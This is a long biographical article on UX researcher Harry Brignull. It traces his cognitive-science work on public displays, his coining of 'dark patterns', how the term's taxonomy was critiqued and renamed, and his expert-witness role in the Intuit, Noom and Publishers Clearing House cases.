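# Harry Brignull: from cognitive science to expert on deceptive design

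## What did Brignull study, and what work did he do as a designer?

Harry Brignull is a British user experience researcher and designer who coined the term "dark patterns" in 2010 for interfaces that trick users. He trained in psychology and cognitive science at the University of Sussex, where he studied how people behave around large screens in public places. He then worked on websites, apps and other products for companies, and continued this work while campaigning against deceptive design.

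In *Deceptive Patterns* (2023), Brignull defines user experience (UX) as what a person perceives or feels when interacting with a product over a period of time. The profession that researches and designs these experiences is also called UX. What makes an experience good depends on its purpose. People paying for something online want to finish the form quickly, while people who switch on a games console want to savour the experience. A UX designer has to fit a company's goals to the needs and psychology of its users, usually using sketches, diagrams and models to discuss with the rest of the team.

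The academic field behind the profession is human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers and how to design systems for them. In *Clear Reporting & Critical Thinking* (2010), a post on his blog 90 Percent of Everything, Brignull wrote that almost everyone doing this kind of research in the early 1990s had a background in psychology, and hardly anyone used the phrase "user experience". Researchers kept up with the field by reading photocopied journal articles and conference papers. By 2010, he thought people in the profession needed reminding of those roots.

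A design pattern is a reusable solution to a common problem in building interfaces. Brignull's example is the sign-in box, familiar to most web users, which has a username field above a password field, a button, and a link for forgotten passwords. An A/B test is an experiment that shows two versions of a page to random groups of users and compares how many in each group take the desired action. A shop that wants more people on its mailing list might test two wordings of the invitation and keep the one that brings in more sign-ups. The test measures what people clicked, but it doesn't show whether they understood what they were agreeing to.

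### Psychology and cognitive science at Sussex

Brignull took a first degree in psychology and then an MSc in Human Centred Computer Systems, both at the University of Sussex, according to a biographical note in the proceedings of the university's *Human Centred Technology Workshop 2003*. In December 2003, when the note appeared, he was in the final year of his PhD and also held a research fellowship on Dynamo, a project to build a large shared display. His official biography, Deceptive Patterns' *Dr Harry Brignull*, gives the subject of his doctorate as cognitive science. A May 2006 blog post, *User experience of Community Displays*, recommended the thesis and quoted long extracts from its summary.

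Yvonne Rogers, a professor of HCI, taught Brignull through all three of his degrees. In the book's *Acknowledgments* he thanks her for that, for introducing him to HCI and interaction design, and for helping with the book some twenty years later. He dedicated the book to the memory of Mike Scaife, "whose mentorship set me on this path". The earliest item in the publication list *Author: Harry Brignull* is a 2002 paper by Rogers, Brignull and Scaife on interactive visualisations that help people think and work together.

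Brignull did his doctoral research in the Interact Lab, part of the Department of Informatics at the University of Sussex. The lab's director, Geraldine Fitzpatrick, had come to Sussex from the consultancy Sapient, where she was senior manager of user experience, so students in the lab would have encountered commercial UX work before leaving the university.

### Getting people to use a screen in public

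In the early 2000s, researchers were starting to move large interactive screens from offices and classrooms into cafés, common rooms and conference halls. Some researchers thought several people should be able to use a screen at once, but many of the systems in development relied on touch-screens, which made people take turns. A more basic problem was that members of the public often would not go near the screens.

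Brignull and Rogers (2003), in *Enticing People to Interact with Large Public Displays in Public Spaces*, attributed much of that reluctance to embarrassment, because people worry about looking foolish when others can watch them use a screen. To study the problem, they built the Opinionizer, a large display where guests could add their opinions for everyone to read, and set it up at two real social gatherings, one of them a welcome event for postgraduates. They watched how groups moved towards the screen, gathered round it, and changed from onlookers into participants and back again.

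They described three zones of activity. In the outermost, people eat, drink and talk, and are only dimly aware of the screen. Closer in, they read it, discuss it and watch somebody else use it. In the innermost zone they use it themselves. Each step inward makes a person more conspicuous, so the designer's main problem is getting people to move from one zone to the next. Two parties are a narrow base for a general account of public behaviour, but the account has lasted. Researchers now commonly use "honeypot effect" for the way a crowd round a display draws a bigger crowd, and later work with video logs has found that even bystanders who ignore a display influence where its users stand.

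Before settling the design of Dynamo, the Sussex researchers studied the postgraduate party, the store room of an audio-visual support team at a conference, and the common room of a sixth-form college, where students of 17 to 19 relax, socialise and work. In the store room and the common room, Brignull and Fitzpatrick reported in the University of Sussex proceedings, people often pinned information to walls and noticeboards even though they had mobile phones and could get to the web elsewhere. Unlike a phone, a wall gives people a place to run into each other and solve problems they had not planned to discuss. Passers-by can also see what their colleagues are doing and join in if they have something to offer, which the researchers called "overseeing", a term from earlier studies of work. A group could also crowd round a paper document or pass it from hand to hand.

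From these observations the team listed what a communal display should do. It should let people post notices, look at material together, leave in the middle of something and come back to it later, and take their files away with them. It should also give them some privacy in the shared space and a way to clear up clutter. The last two requirements, which are the most telling for Brignull's later interests, were that joining in should take little time, effort or money, and that the interface should be visible enough for people to learn it by watching.

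Dynamo, which the Sussex lab developed with researchers at the University of Nottingham, was an attempt to meet those requirements. Several people could work on the surface at once, each with a mouse and keyboard. They plugged in memory sticks, cameras or music players and dragged files onto the screen. Each user had a "personal palette", similar to the Windows taskbar, and could give someone a file by dropping it on that person's palette. A technique the team named "carving" let users mark off an area of the screen as their own, decide who else could use its contents, and leave them there safely while they went to a lesson. Registration was optional but brought some benefits.

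The team then put Dynamo into the sixth-form common room of a Brighton college for a planned two-week study. They reported heavy use in results published in 2004. Students shared photographs, video clips and websites, and the screens gave them something to socialise around. Much of this mirrored what they already did in the room, and some of it went further. The study is good evidence that teenagers will take up such a system without being told to. It is harder to say whether they would have kept using it, because novelty could explain some of the enthusiasm in a trial planned to last only two weeks.

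Brignull's thesis, "Understanding and Designing for the Voluntary Adoption of Community Displays", deals with this question of take-up in general terms. In the extracts in *User experience of Community Displays*, he divides earlier research by setting. "One shot" settings are occasions such as festivals, conferences and parties. "On-going" settings are places such as cafés and common rooms, which an established community uses regularly for months or years. The Opinionizer parties were one-shot settings, and the common room was an on-going one, although the team watched Dynamo there for only a fraction of the time in that definition.

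Brignull argued that the way interaction spreads out through a space is crucial to whether people adopt a public display. He used "flow" to mean how people move through the space, and "honey pot" to mean the area around the display where they congregate because of what it offers them. People who could see others using the display while going about their own business had a chance to join in. In his studies, people also learned how to use a display mainly by watching others. If that is right, a designer who wants people to use a public display should think about where it stands and who can see it in use before writing instructions.

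### Design work for companies

Brignull's consultancy work goes back to 2006, according to *A spotlight on deceptive design*, a copy of his own website. The clients listed there are Spotify, the education publisher Pearson, the British tax authority HMRC, the workplace pension provider Smart Pension and the Telegraph newspaper. The author note in the *Epilogue* to his book lists the same five. Neither list includes dates or duties, and there is little other public information about his work for Spotify, Pearson and HMRC.

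In October 2010, Brignull was a user experience consultant at Madgex, a company in Brighton. That month, a school psychologist who had come across the Dynamo research as a student, and still thought it seminal, profiled him in *Words of Wisdom (and more) from Harry Brignull* (2010). Brignull described his job then as a blend of user research, interaction design and "process consultancy". According to a short biography in the web design magazine A List Apart, *Harry Brignull*, he worked in Brighton and London on problems ranging from iPad apps to self-install broadband packages. Customers who install broadband themselves have to connect everything at home without help, and designers treat that first encounter as part of the product. Brignull gave a talk on the subject.

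He wrote about design while working as a designer. The posts in the *Author Archives* of 90 Percent of Everything are mostly practical. They include free icons that the Madgex design team used in its wireframes (bare sketches of a page's layout), news of monthly UX meet-ups in Brighton, and five "antipatterns", or common mistakes, to avoid in log-in and registration pages. Brignull also explained how to record a mobile phone test cheaply with two webcams, and discussed people who lie to get into user research for the money, typically £50 for an hour.

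Brignull wrote his later posts as a freelancer. He described setting up a usability lab, with a separate viewing room, for the Telegraph's UX team. The team used Macs, which ruled out one of the usual recording programs, and an alternative kept failing on their MacBooks. He also gave advice on going freelance and on getting hired, having helped some of his clients recruit designers. In 2015 he ran a workshop at Google's Campus London on user journey mapping, which means charting the steps a customer goes through.

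At Smart Pension he moved into management. His online CV, *Harry Brignull*, describes him as the "accountable design owner" in 2021 for a new design system (a shared set of interface components and rules for using them) for Keystone, the company's pensions platform. Brignull managed a team of designers, writers and researchers who overhauled the platform's structure and usability, and the platform came to handle more than $6 billion of assets. In 2022, as Head of Innovation, he was responsible for turning the company's internal data dashboards into a product, Smart Analytics, which reached a few thousand users in the UK.

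This is Brignull's own account of his duties, and it contains little about results. It does establish that he had first-hand knowledge of commercial design, including managing designers.

### Persuasion as the common thread

His research on displays and his later campaign both concern how a design gets people to act, though that connection is an interpretation. Brignull says the campaign was partly inspired by his interest in design patterns, and the "path" in the dedication to Scaife could equally mean HCI in general.

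Even so, someone who wants students to try a screen in a common room needs to know what people notice, how much effort will put them off, and when they will follow the example of others, and someone who wants to slip insurance into a customer's shopping basket can use the same knowledge. The difference is that using the screen was "voluntary", as the title of the thesis puts it, while a trick works only on people who have not seen what they are getting into. Students could ignore Dynamo altogether or use it without registering, and they could learn what it involved by watching their friends.

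In the years in between, Brignull often wrote about persuasion on his blog, mostly favourably. He began a post about how disruptive products win acceptance with the chief engineer of the British Post Office, who in 1878 saw no need for the telephone because Britain had plenty of messenger boys. He welcomed a new website where companies could share the results of their A/B tests. He also discussed the psychology behind the "call to action", the part of a page that prompts the visitor to do something. He thought marketers deserved their bad reputation for targeted messages because of creepy emails and adverts that follow people around, but he believed that a company could give its customers a lovely experience by targeting them properly.

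In his 2023 book, Brignull writes that design today is far less about decoration than about persuading and influencing people, and that the same research methods can help or harm users, depending on what the business owner intends.

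## How did "dark patterns" begin, and what did the website achieve?

In May 2010, while preparing a conference talk, Brignull first wrote about interfaces that use persuasion against people. In his book, he remembers sitting at his kitchen table, worrying that the subject would not fill 20 minutes. Then he looked for examples and kept finding more. Another designer, Cennydd Bowles, helped him with the talk.

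Brignull publicly proposed the name "dark patterns" in a blog post on 8 July 2010, because these designs had no name (Brignull, 2010, *Dark Patterns*). He asked readers for examples to show at the UX Brighton conference in September and offered some of his own. Budget airlines put insurance in customers' baskets. Facebook made it hard to cut down a list of friends or move content out of public view. Some mailing lists required a long-forgotten password to unsubscribe, and some services asked for a user's email login to find friends, then wrote to those friends in the user's name. Supermarkets sold goods in bundles of different sizes so that shoppers could not compare prices. Brignull wanted tricks used by "above-board" companies rather than outright scams, which he thought clumsy and easy to spot. His campaign came to depend on the fact that such companies have reputations to protect.

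The website followed within weeks. The domain darkpatterns.org was registered on 28 July, and Brignull wrote in *Dark Patterns*, a 2011 article for A List Apart, that he created the site in August 2010. The video of his UX Brighton talk, *Dark Patterns* (2010), is dated 13 September. Writers disagree about when he coined the term. Sheidlower's *Legal phrase* (2022), a message to a mailing list about American English, puts it in August, and others use the date of the domain registration. The blog post of 8 July is earlier than both, so its date is the best one for the first public use. Brignull's recollection of the May notes does not establish whether he had the phrase by then.

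Press coverage began almost at once. Engadget's writer had expected to see new tricks in the talk but recognised nearly all of them, according to the technology site's 21 September post, *'Dark Patterns' gives name and definition to scammy web design practices*. Big, respectable brands used the tricks, which showed how little stigma they carried. The blog post *Worst practices on the web* used Facebook as its example. On 2 October, Digital Strategy Consulting's *Top brands named and shamed for web design tricks* (2010) listed Facebook, Yahoo, Ryanair and the electrical retailer Comet among the brands on Brignull's site. Brignull told the trade publication that the tricks were like a supermarket manager slipping something into a shopper's trolley. He objected on ethical grounds but did not accuse the companies of breaking the law. He thought the tricks did most harm to people who were less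 experienced online.

### The definition and the first categories

In 2010, Brignull defined a dark pattern as a user interface "carefully crafted to trick users into doing things", such as buying insurance with a purchase or signing up for recurring bills. He contrasted dark patterns with antipatterns, which are only mistakes. For example, a checkout page that wipes the customer's address after a typing error is an antipattern, which hurts both the shop and the customer. If the page adds insurance without asking, that is a dark pattern, because someone has used their knowledge of how people skim a page to make money from them.

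The distinction depends on intention, which is hard to see from outside, as Brignull admitted in the 2011 article. Some businesses, he wrote, arrive at dark patterns "by mistake or misadventure", get used to the income, and then find that no manager wants to be responsible for an overnight drop in profits.

The site sorted its examples into types with memorable names. "Sneak into basket" is the airline insurance trick. A "roach motel", named after an American cockroach trap, is easy to get into and hard to leave, such as a subscription that takes one click to start and a phone call to stop. "Privacy Zuckering", named after Facebook's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, means using confusing wording and settings to get people to share more about themselves than they intended. The early list also had "disguised ads", such as adverts that look like the download button on a download site, and "forced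 information disclosure", where a site demands personal details that are not necessary for a transaction.

Forced continuity was originally called "silent credit card roll-over". According to the original wiki page, Dark Patterns' *Forced Continuity*, Brignull changed the name because marketers already had a name for the practice. The page defined it as a free trial that requires a credit card and turns into a paid service, without an adequate reminder or a quick and easy way to cancel.

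In the 2011 article, Brignull treated the deceptiveness of free trials that turn into paid subscriptions as a matter of degree. Apple's MobileMe, an online storage and email service, explained the charge prominently above the credit card form and emailed customers seven days before the trial ended. A DVD rental company explained the charge just as clearly but sent no reminder, and Brignull was unsure what to think of that. Reminders reduce the number of people who go on to pay, and a company that posts discs around the country may not be able to afford free trials without income from customers who forget to cancel. He had no such doubts about a credit rating service whose explanation began by suggesting that it needed a card number to check the customer's identity. Only people who read to the end learned that it would bill them every month.

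### Three ways to ask for consent

The article's best-known argument compares three versions of a form that asks customers whether they want marketing messages. One has clearly labelled boxes to tick for yes, so anyone who ignores them receives nothing. Another makes people choose an answer before they can submit the form. Brignull considered both honest. In the remaining version, a tick in the first box means no but a tick in the second means yes, so customers who tick both boxes or neither agree to some messages. To refuse everything, they have to tick only the first box.

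An invented example shows why the mixed form would probably win an A/B test. Suppose 100 customers reach the page, 60 of them ignore the boxes, and a quarter of customers want the messages, whether or not they read the boxes. The clear opt-in form gets 10 sign-ups, from the willing customers among the 40 who read it. The compulsory question gets 25, because everyone has to answer. The mixed form gets at least 70, from the 60 customers who ignored the boxes and the 10 careful readers who wanted messages. Of those 70 people, 45 did not want the messages, but a test that counts sign-ups would record them as successes too.

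Brignull set this as an exercise for the reader and did not report a real test, but such forms existed. In October 2010, Wired magazine's sign-up form had four rows of boxes that alternated between opting in and opting out. In *A paraphrased transcript of my talk at SMX Munich 2013* (2013), Brignull showed a Royal Mail page with two rows that worked in opposite directions. He compared it to a trammel net, which has layers of different mesh, so a fish that gets past one layer is caught in another.

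Brignull objected to relying on one method and one number. He argued that a customer's split-second action on a website doesn't capture their wider trust in the company, and that a sign-up count doesn't show how many people are later angered by the unwanted email. He recommended watching people use the product in face-to-face usability tests, and thought a video of angry customers could get even a hard-headed chief executive's attention. But he recognised that these sessions are expensive and produce opinions rather than statistics, so a business that runs on numbers is unlikely to change its habits. He warned that if every such business keeps whichever version wins, A/B testing may push the whole web towards dark patterns without anyone having decided on it.

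### Naming, shaming and a code of ethics

Brignull did not expect the market to correct this, even though in standard economic theory customers leave a business that treats them badly. People who have not noticed a trick have no reason to leave, and a few dollars for "order processing" is too little to make most people start again on another site. His remedy was publicity. The site's main page, Dark Patterns, invited visitors to embarrass organisations into stopping. Anyone could add examples until vandalism led him to close the wiki and take submissions by email.

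An early page of the site explained how the publicity was meant to work. Consumers who knew the tricks could watch out for them, and brand owners would fear bad press. Designers would have what Dark Patterns called "ammunition to refuse unethical requests" from clients and bosses. A designer told to tick the insurance box in advance could answer that the profession considered this unethical and that the company might end up on the site. This argument would be convincing only if the profession had taken that position, and at UX Brighton Brignull called for a code of ethics. He also wanted professional associations to declare the practices unethical, Angeles reported in *Dark Patterns*. Angeles thought this principle was as simple as medicine's "first, do no harm". Brignull later proposed an annual award for the worst offenders to draw regular public and media attention, according to Creative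 Bloq's *UX designer launches Dark Patterns Awards*.

The campaign's greatest success was getting Audible, the audiobook company, to change its checkout. On 12 October 2010 the software developer Simon Willison reported Audible to the site for selling a $7.49 "gold membership" without making clear at the checkout that the charge recurred every month. Willison (2010), in *12th October 2010*, wrote that he had "just submitted" the example, and the site did not exist in May, so the "May 2010" in the wiki page's heading is almost certainly wrong. Six days after the complaint, Audible replied on the wiki, promising to "refine the wording of our offers and clarify our recurring billing practices" and inviting the site's community to check the result. It changed the checkout before the end of the month, and the wiki recorded that the dark pattern was gone.

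One user's complaint had changed a large company's checkout within weeks, at almost no cost. But the company later appeared on Brignull's site in a 2017 entry about an Audible trial that was free for a month and then became a paid service, and HallOfShame.Design's *Amazon* (2024) described Audible subscriptions as hard to cancel. Nobody has independently checked these entries, and they concern different designs from the one Willison reported. Still, bad publicity seems to have fixed one page without resolving complaints about how the company sold subscriptions.

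Brignull's other evidence from this period is weaker. Before mid-2010, the travel site hotels.com hid taxes and fees until the end of the booking. It then began to show full prices in its search results, and later won customer service awards in Germany and Denmark. The redesign may not have been the reason for the awards, and Brignull gave no sales figures. In his 2013 talk, he said that a few companies had "actually been embarrassed into changing" by press coverage of his website, which is a modest claim after three years.

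In 2011 Brignull was doubtful about regulation. He wrote that new rules would be "tricky" because there were so many possible ways around them, and that the site seemed to be making progress for the time being. The credit rating service's wording supported his doubts, since he thought it misled people while avoiding legal trouble. But companies could also get around publicity by waiting for it to pass or switching to a trick that nobody had reported yet. In a chapter on Deceptive Patterns, he has since described his early hopes for shaming and ethics codes as "a little naive".

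### What researchers did with the categories

By 2018 Brignull's list had become a standard reference for UX designers, though academics had written little about it. Gray, Kou and colleagues tested how well it fitted the examples people were sharing in *The Dark (Patterns) Side of UX Design*, published that year. Two researchers at Purdue University in the United States, one with a background in UX and one in computer science, spent two months collecting 118 examples, mostly from social media and designers' blogs. Only four came from darkpatterns.org. The team first sorted the examples using Brignull's list, which had eleven types by then. Most of the examples fitted, but the types overlapped and weren't all the same kind of category. For instance, "disguised ad" describes a sort of content, while "misdirection" describes a general tactic that a designer could use almost anywhere.

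The team therefore started again and grouped the examples by what the designer seemed to be trying to do. They arrived at five strategies, which included all of Brignull's types.

| Strategy | What the designer does | Brignull's types |
|---|---|---|
| Nagging | Keeps interrupting users with something other than their task | None |
| Obstruction | Makes a task harder than it needs to be, to put people off | Roach motel, price comparison prevention |
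| Sneaking | Hides, disguises or delays information that matters to the user | Forced continuity, hidden costs, sneak into basket, bait and switch |
| Interface interference | Uses layout or wording to favour some choices over others | Disguised ad, trick questions, misdirection |
| Forced action | Makes users do one thing to get access to another | Privacy Zuckering, friend spam |

Nagging was the clearest addition. When Instagram asked people to turn on notifications, it offered only "Not Now" and "OK", so they couldn't refuse permanently. The request doesn't hide anything or trick anyone, so it fits Brignull's definition poorly, even though many designers call such requests dark patterns.

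Gray and colleagues also found the definition incomplete. It refers to users' interests without specifying which users or which interests. It does not cover people who want an app to manipulate them a little, as someone trying to exercise more might. It also leaves open whether a design that began innocently can become a dark pattern as technology or habits change. These are fair objections to a definition that Brignull wrote to start a campaign. The Purdue study used examples that people chose to share, so it shows what designers objected to, not how common each practice was.

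In 2019, Arunesh Mathur and colleagues examined about 11,000 shopping websites and found 1,818 dark patterns, which they sorted into 15 types. Researchers could now count dark patterns, at least in online shopping, instead of relying on anecdotes.

Other writers looked for what the examples had in common. Miquel-Ribé (2019), in *Dark User Experience*, observed that ordinary design patterns solve problems for users while dark patterns solve them for businesses. An Australian government review, the Data Standards Body's *Patterns in the Dark* (2024), began with the cognitive biases, or regular errors in judgement and decision-making, that the designs exploit. Particular tricks change with technology, law and fashion, so a catalogue of examples dates faster than an account of why people fall for them. The review also raised the concern that companies were using artificial intelligence to fit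 the tricks to each customer.

Another objection is that the idea adds little to existing law. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Bringing Dark Patterns to Light*, a comment to the US consumer protection agency (the Federal Trade Commission), argued that most dark patterns are modern versions of practices that laws against deception, fraud and unfairness already cover. Brignull's first blog post partly supports this. He pointed out that US email rules already banned making people log in to unsubscribe, but that senders widely ignored the ban. Even where a practice is already illegal, a name that helps people recognise and report it can be useful.

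Brignull has since qualified his 2010 definition. In Deceptive Patterns' *Diving into the world of deception*, the web version of his book's introduction, he calls its wording "a little out of date". Elsewhere in the book he accepts that some of these designs are "profitable accidents", such as a subscription offer whose writer was careless about explaining the charges. He claims credit for launching the initiative and defining "a dozen or so" of the first terms, and says he has since been mainly an educator, campaigner and amplifier of other people's work.

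### From "dark" to "deceptive"

The word "dark" also drew criticism. Keith objected in *Deceptive dark patterns* that it added to the habit of associating darkness with bad things. He guessed that Brignull would choose another phrase if he were starting again, but thought it was a bit late to change. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said in *What are deceptive design patterns?* that it was avoiding the older term, and linked equating "dark" with "bad" to white supremacy.

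Brignull changed the name anyway. The site had moved to deceptive.design by April 2022, according to a message in the mailing-list discussion *Legal phrase*. An earlier version of Deceptive Patterns' *About us* says that Kaushalya Gupta and the Tech Policy Design Lab, part of the World Wide Web Foundation, advised the change. The stated reason was to avoid language that might carry negative associations or reinforce harmful stereotypes. A notice on the site, which a student quoted in *darkpatterns.org has been changed to deceptive.design*, also called the new term "clearer".

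The site's full term is now "manipulative, deceptive and coercive patterns", shortened to "deceptive patterns". The short form describes some of the designs better than others. Instagram's repeated request, for example, is a nuisance but deceives nobody. Some of the types also have plainer names now. The site files the 2017 Audible entry under "hidden subscription", although the researchers who submitted it called it "forced continuity".

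Lawyers have reasons to keep the older term, "dark pattern". In US federal law, "deceptive" has a narrow technical meaning, so a lawyer who calls a design a "deceptive pattern" may seem to be alleging a particular offence. "Dark pattern" has no such history, and EU law now defines it. In Deceptive Patterns' *A primer on design industry terminology*, Brignull expects the older term to last in law for that reason, despite its shortcomings. He advises everyone else to describe the specific design they mean and accept that the terminology will keep changing.

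## What has Brignull done as an expert witness and adviser?

Lawyers who sue over a deceptive design have to show that it would mislead ordinary customers. Some have used Brignull's opinion on that question since at least 2020. An expert witness gives a court an opinion on matters that need specialist knowledge. In a dispute about a subscription, a design expert goes through the sign-up and cancellation screens in the order a customer would see them, notes the wording, size, colour and position of anything about money, and gives an opinion on whether an ordinary user would notice and understand those details. In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Customers can describe their own experience, but the people suing also need evidence about how the screens would affect people in general.

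*Leveraging interdisciplinary methods for evidence collection in enforcement* (Gunawan, Gray and colleagues, 2025) compares how researchers and regulators gather evidence of dark patterns. Of the 79 studies it started from, 36 relied on experts who checked interfaces against a list of known types, and 14 ran experiments. An expert can catch tricks that appear only as a user moves from screen to screen, but the work is slow and depends on the expert's knowledge. An expert can also establish that a warning is small, pale and far from the button, and use psychology to explain why people would miss it. Someone has to test the page on users, ideally against another version, to find out how many people do miss it.

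Brignull's speaker biography on Rosenverse, a site for design talks, lists three cases in which he has worked as an expert witness: Arena v. Intuit, Nichols v. Noom and FTC v. Publishers Clearing House.

### Faint text in Arena v. Intuit

In 2019, customers of Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax, brought a class action alleging that the company had fooled them into paying for a service they could have had for free. Intuit replied that the case did not belong in court because its terms of use required customers to give up class actions and take disputes to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a judge. Few people will pursue a small claim alone, so it mattered a great deal whether the customers had agreed to those terms. The court cited an opinion from Brignull on this question, not on how Intuit sold its tax service.

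The screen at issue was the TurboTax sign-in page. Below the "Sign In" button, a line in italics said that customers who clicked it agreed to the "Turbo Terms of Use" and the "TurboTax Terms of Use". Both names were light blue links, but only the second led to the arbitration clause. Under California law, terms can bind customers who never read them if a reasonably careful internet user would have noticed that the terms existed.

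Judge Charles Breyer ruled for the customers on 12 March 2020. According to the law firm WSGR, he relied on four facts. The links were in a contrasting colour but were not underlined, and the notice was in the lightest type on the page. The two links had confusingly similar names, and fewer than 0.55 percent of the users who logged in between January and April 2019 had clicked on the link to the terms. Breyer found that ordinary customers would more easily miss words printed "in a significantly fainter font" than the rest of the page. He added that Brignull's expert opinion supported this conclusion, and Brignull quotes the passage in his online CV.

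The click figure is weaker evidence than it looks because people seldom open a link to legal terms even when they notice it, so the figure can't distinguish customers who missed the link from those who saw it and didn't care. An opinion on what people notice in faint type addresses the point more directly, though it is still a prediction rather than a count of users who noticed the link.

Intuit appealed and won. On 11 August 2020, in *Andrew Dohrmann v. Intuit, Inc*, two of the three Ninth Circuit judges sent the dispute to arbitration. They considered the notice conspicuous because it was the only text in italics, it was directly below the button, and the page was fairly uncluttered. In a footnote that didn't name Brignull, they wrote that whether text is conspicuous was a question of law, so the opinion of the customers' "cognitive science expert" did not affect the answer. Under the California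 ruling they followed, judges decide this question themselves when the only important evidence is screenshots that both sides accept as genuine.

The third judge, Hilda Tagle, dissented. She thought that two sets of terms on one sign-in screen were enough to confuse a careful user, and that the colour and position of the links hid the terms further. She added that people expect to see the terms of a contract before the place where they sign, not after it. Counting Breyer, four judges had now studied the same small box and split evenly on what a reasonable person would notice, so evidence about how people read screens would probably have been useful. The rule does have a practical advantage, because without it both sides in every dispute over a sign-in page might need to call a psychologist.

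Because of the reversal, Breyer's finding no longer supports any decision in the case. The majority treated Brignull's opinion as irrelevant to the question before them, and did not conclude that he was wrong about faint text or that his methods were poor. Their ruling was unpublished, so in that court it generally does not bind later judges. The full court refused to rehear the case on 2 October 2020, and on 12 November the two sides signed a settlement that still needed Breyer's approval, according to Tax Notes' *Settlement Reached in Intuit Free File Class Action Suit* (2020). Brignull's CV quotes the finding without mentioning the appeal, which is a serious omission, because a reader would assume that the finding still stood.

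### Noom's trial subscriptions

Nichols v. Noom concerned an entire sign-up process. Customers of Noom, which sells a weight-loss app, sued the company in a New York federal court in May 2020. They alleged that its cheap or free trial turned into a nonrefundable subscription that cost as much as $199, charged in advance for up to eight months.

The *Fourth Amended Class Action Complaint* (2022), by the plaintiffs' law firm Wittels McInturff Palikovic, describes the screens Noom showed new customers. Customers answered many questions about their weight, health and habits, then saw a prediction of when they would reach their ideal weight. Noom offered them a "risk free" 14-day trial and invited them to pick a fair price for it, typically $1, $3, $10 or $18.37, with $10 already selected. On the next page, a clock gave them 15 minutes to claim their "personalized plan". The payment page was the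 first to mention automatic renewal, in small, pale print below colourful logos. Text near the card number promised that Noom would charge only the trial price, and another line read "No commitment".

Brignull wrote a preliminary report for the plaintiffs, which the complaint summarises. He concluded that Noom's business relied on a "hidden subscription", his newer name for forced continuity, and that several other patterns made it more effective. He counted 58 steps in the sign-up process, including a delay while the app pretended to connect to a database. In his view, the length tired people, so they paid less attention to the charges on the last page. He found that the countdown clock had no technical purpose and was meant to hurry people through that page. After sign-up, Noom stopped mentioning the coming charge, and customers could cancel only through a chat inside the app.

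Some of these findings are more secure than others. Anyone can count the steps, or test a countdown by letting it run out and seeing whether the offer disappears. The claim that 58 steps made people read the payment page less carefully is a plausible prediction about behaviour, but the summary gives no measurements of Noom's users to support it. Lawyers also wrote the summary, and they had a strong incentive to choose the most damaging parts of a preliminary report.

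Screens are poor evidence of what a company intended, as Brignull had recognised in 2011. Here the plaintiffs had evidence from a former senior engineer at Noom, who stated that the company had made cancellation difficult "by design". The engineer also explained the small trial fee, which no outside reviewer could have done. So many customers were disputing Noom's charges with their banks that a card processor, which monitored the share of transactions in dispute, had put the company on final notice. Charging each customer $1 for the trial and then charging for the subscription would double the number of transactions and halve the disputed share, even if just as many people complained. According to the engineer, Noom's co-founder Artem Petakov introduced the fee for that reason.

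Noom denied wrongdoing and said its renewal notices and cancellation process were clear and legal. Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2022), filed on 11 February, Noom agreed to pay $56 million in cash, the figure in Brignull's biography, and to give $6 million in subscription credits. Deceptive Patterns' *Noom, Inc* includes the credits in its total of $62 million. The settlement covered about 2 million accounts, so the cash came to roughly $28 per account before legal fees and other costs, although only customers who filed a claim would receive any. Most of the money, $46 million, was for a group that included all the Californians but consisted mainly of people who had hardly used the app or had stopped using it early.

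Noom also agreed to change its design for two years. Several of the changes correspond to points in Brignull's report.

| What Brignull criticised | What Noom agreed to do |
|---|---|
| Faint text as the only mention of automatic renewal | List the renewal terms in a box, with a separate tick or digital signature to accept them |
| "Risk free" claims on the payment page | Remove "100% risk free" and "no commitment" |
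| Silence about the coming charge | For plans of three months or more, send an email before the trial ends giving the deadline, the amount and how to cancel |
| Cancellation through a chat in the app | Keep a cancel button on the account page |
| The 58-step sign-up process | Nothing specific |
| The countdown clock | Nothing specific |

The match doesn't prove that Brignull's report produced the changes. Noom had already added the cancel button and clearer renewal terms around October 2020. The plaintiffs engaged ten consultants and experts, whom the agreement does not name, and they and their experts analysed more than 2 billion records of customers' payments and app use. Both sides could also work out what to fix from federal and Californian laws on automatic renewal. The two items that Noom did not have to change, the long questionnaire and the clock, work by tiring or hurrying people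 instead of hiding the terms.

Magistrate Judge Katharine Parker of the Southern District of New York gave final approval to the settlement in *Nichols v. Noom Inc* (2022) on 12 July 2022. Nobody had objected, and eight customers had opted out. Parker ruled that the settlement was fair, reasonable and adequate, but she did not rule on whether Noom had deceived anyone or whether Brignull's analysis was right. Noom admitted nothing. A company may settle because it expects to lose or because a trial would cost more, so the $56 million does not show how good the expert evidence was.

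### Publishers Clearing House

The third case involved Publishers Clearing House, a marketing company that uses prize draws to sell magazine subscriptions and other goods. In June 2023 the FTC (2023), the US consumer protection agency, accused it of using dark patterns to mislead people about how to enter the draws. The complaint, which MediaPost quoted, alleged that the company's wording and interface made people believe they had to order something to enter, or that an order would improve their chances of winning.

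This deception differs from Noom's because a customer could read every word about the price of a magazine, agree to pay it, and still be buying for a false reason. To judge such a design, an expert would have to examine the route to the entry form, such as whether pages of products come before it and whether the buttons make it clear that customers can skip them. The FTC also accused the company of hiding the total cost of orders, misrepresenting its privacy practices and using misleading email headers (Gorecki and Mon, 2023, *FTC Targets Publishers Clearing House “Dark Patterns” in Sweeping Order*).

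The FTC announced the settlement almost as soon as it filed the complaint. In *Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan*, Khan (2023) confirmed the amount of $18.5 million and wrote that the company's tactics had manipulated older consumers in particular. The proposed order also required the company to overhaul its entry and sales pages and stop adding surprise fees. PYMNTS reported in *FTC Sends $18.5 Million in Refunds After Publishers Clearing House Settlement* that the FTC began sending the money to customers as refunds in April 2025.

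Brignull's biographies list the case among his expert witness work, but do not identify what he examined or which side hired him. The complaint and the settlement came only about a day apart, so there was no trial for him to testify at. As with Noom, the settlement is not a ruling on an expert's opinion.

### How courts test this kind of evidence

American judges can exclude expert evidence that lacks a sound method. Gunawan and colleagues trace the current test to Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, a 1993 case in which the Supreme Court told judges to look at an expert's methodology and the science behind it. Before that, judges mainly asked whether others in the field generally accepted the technique.

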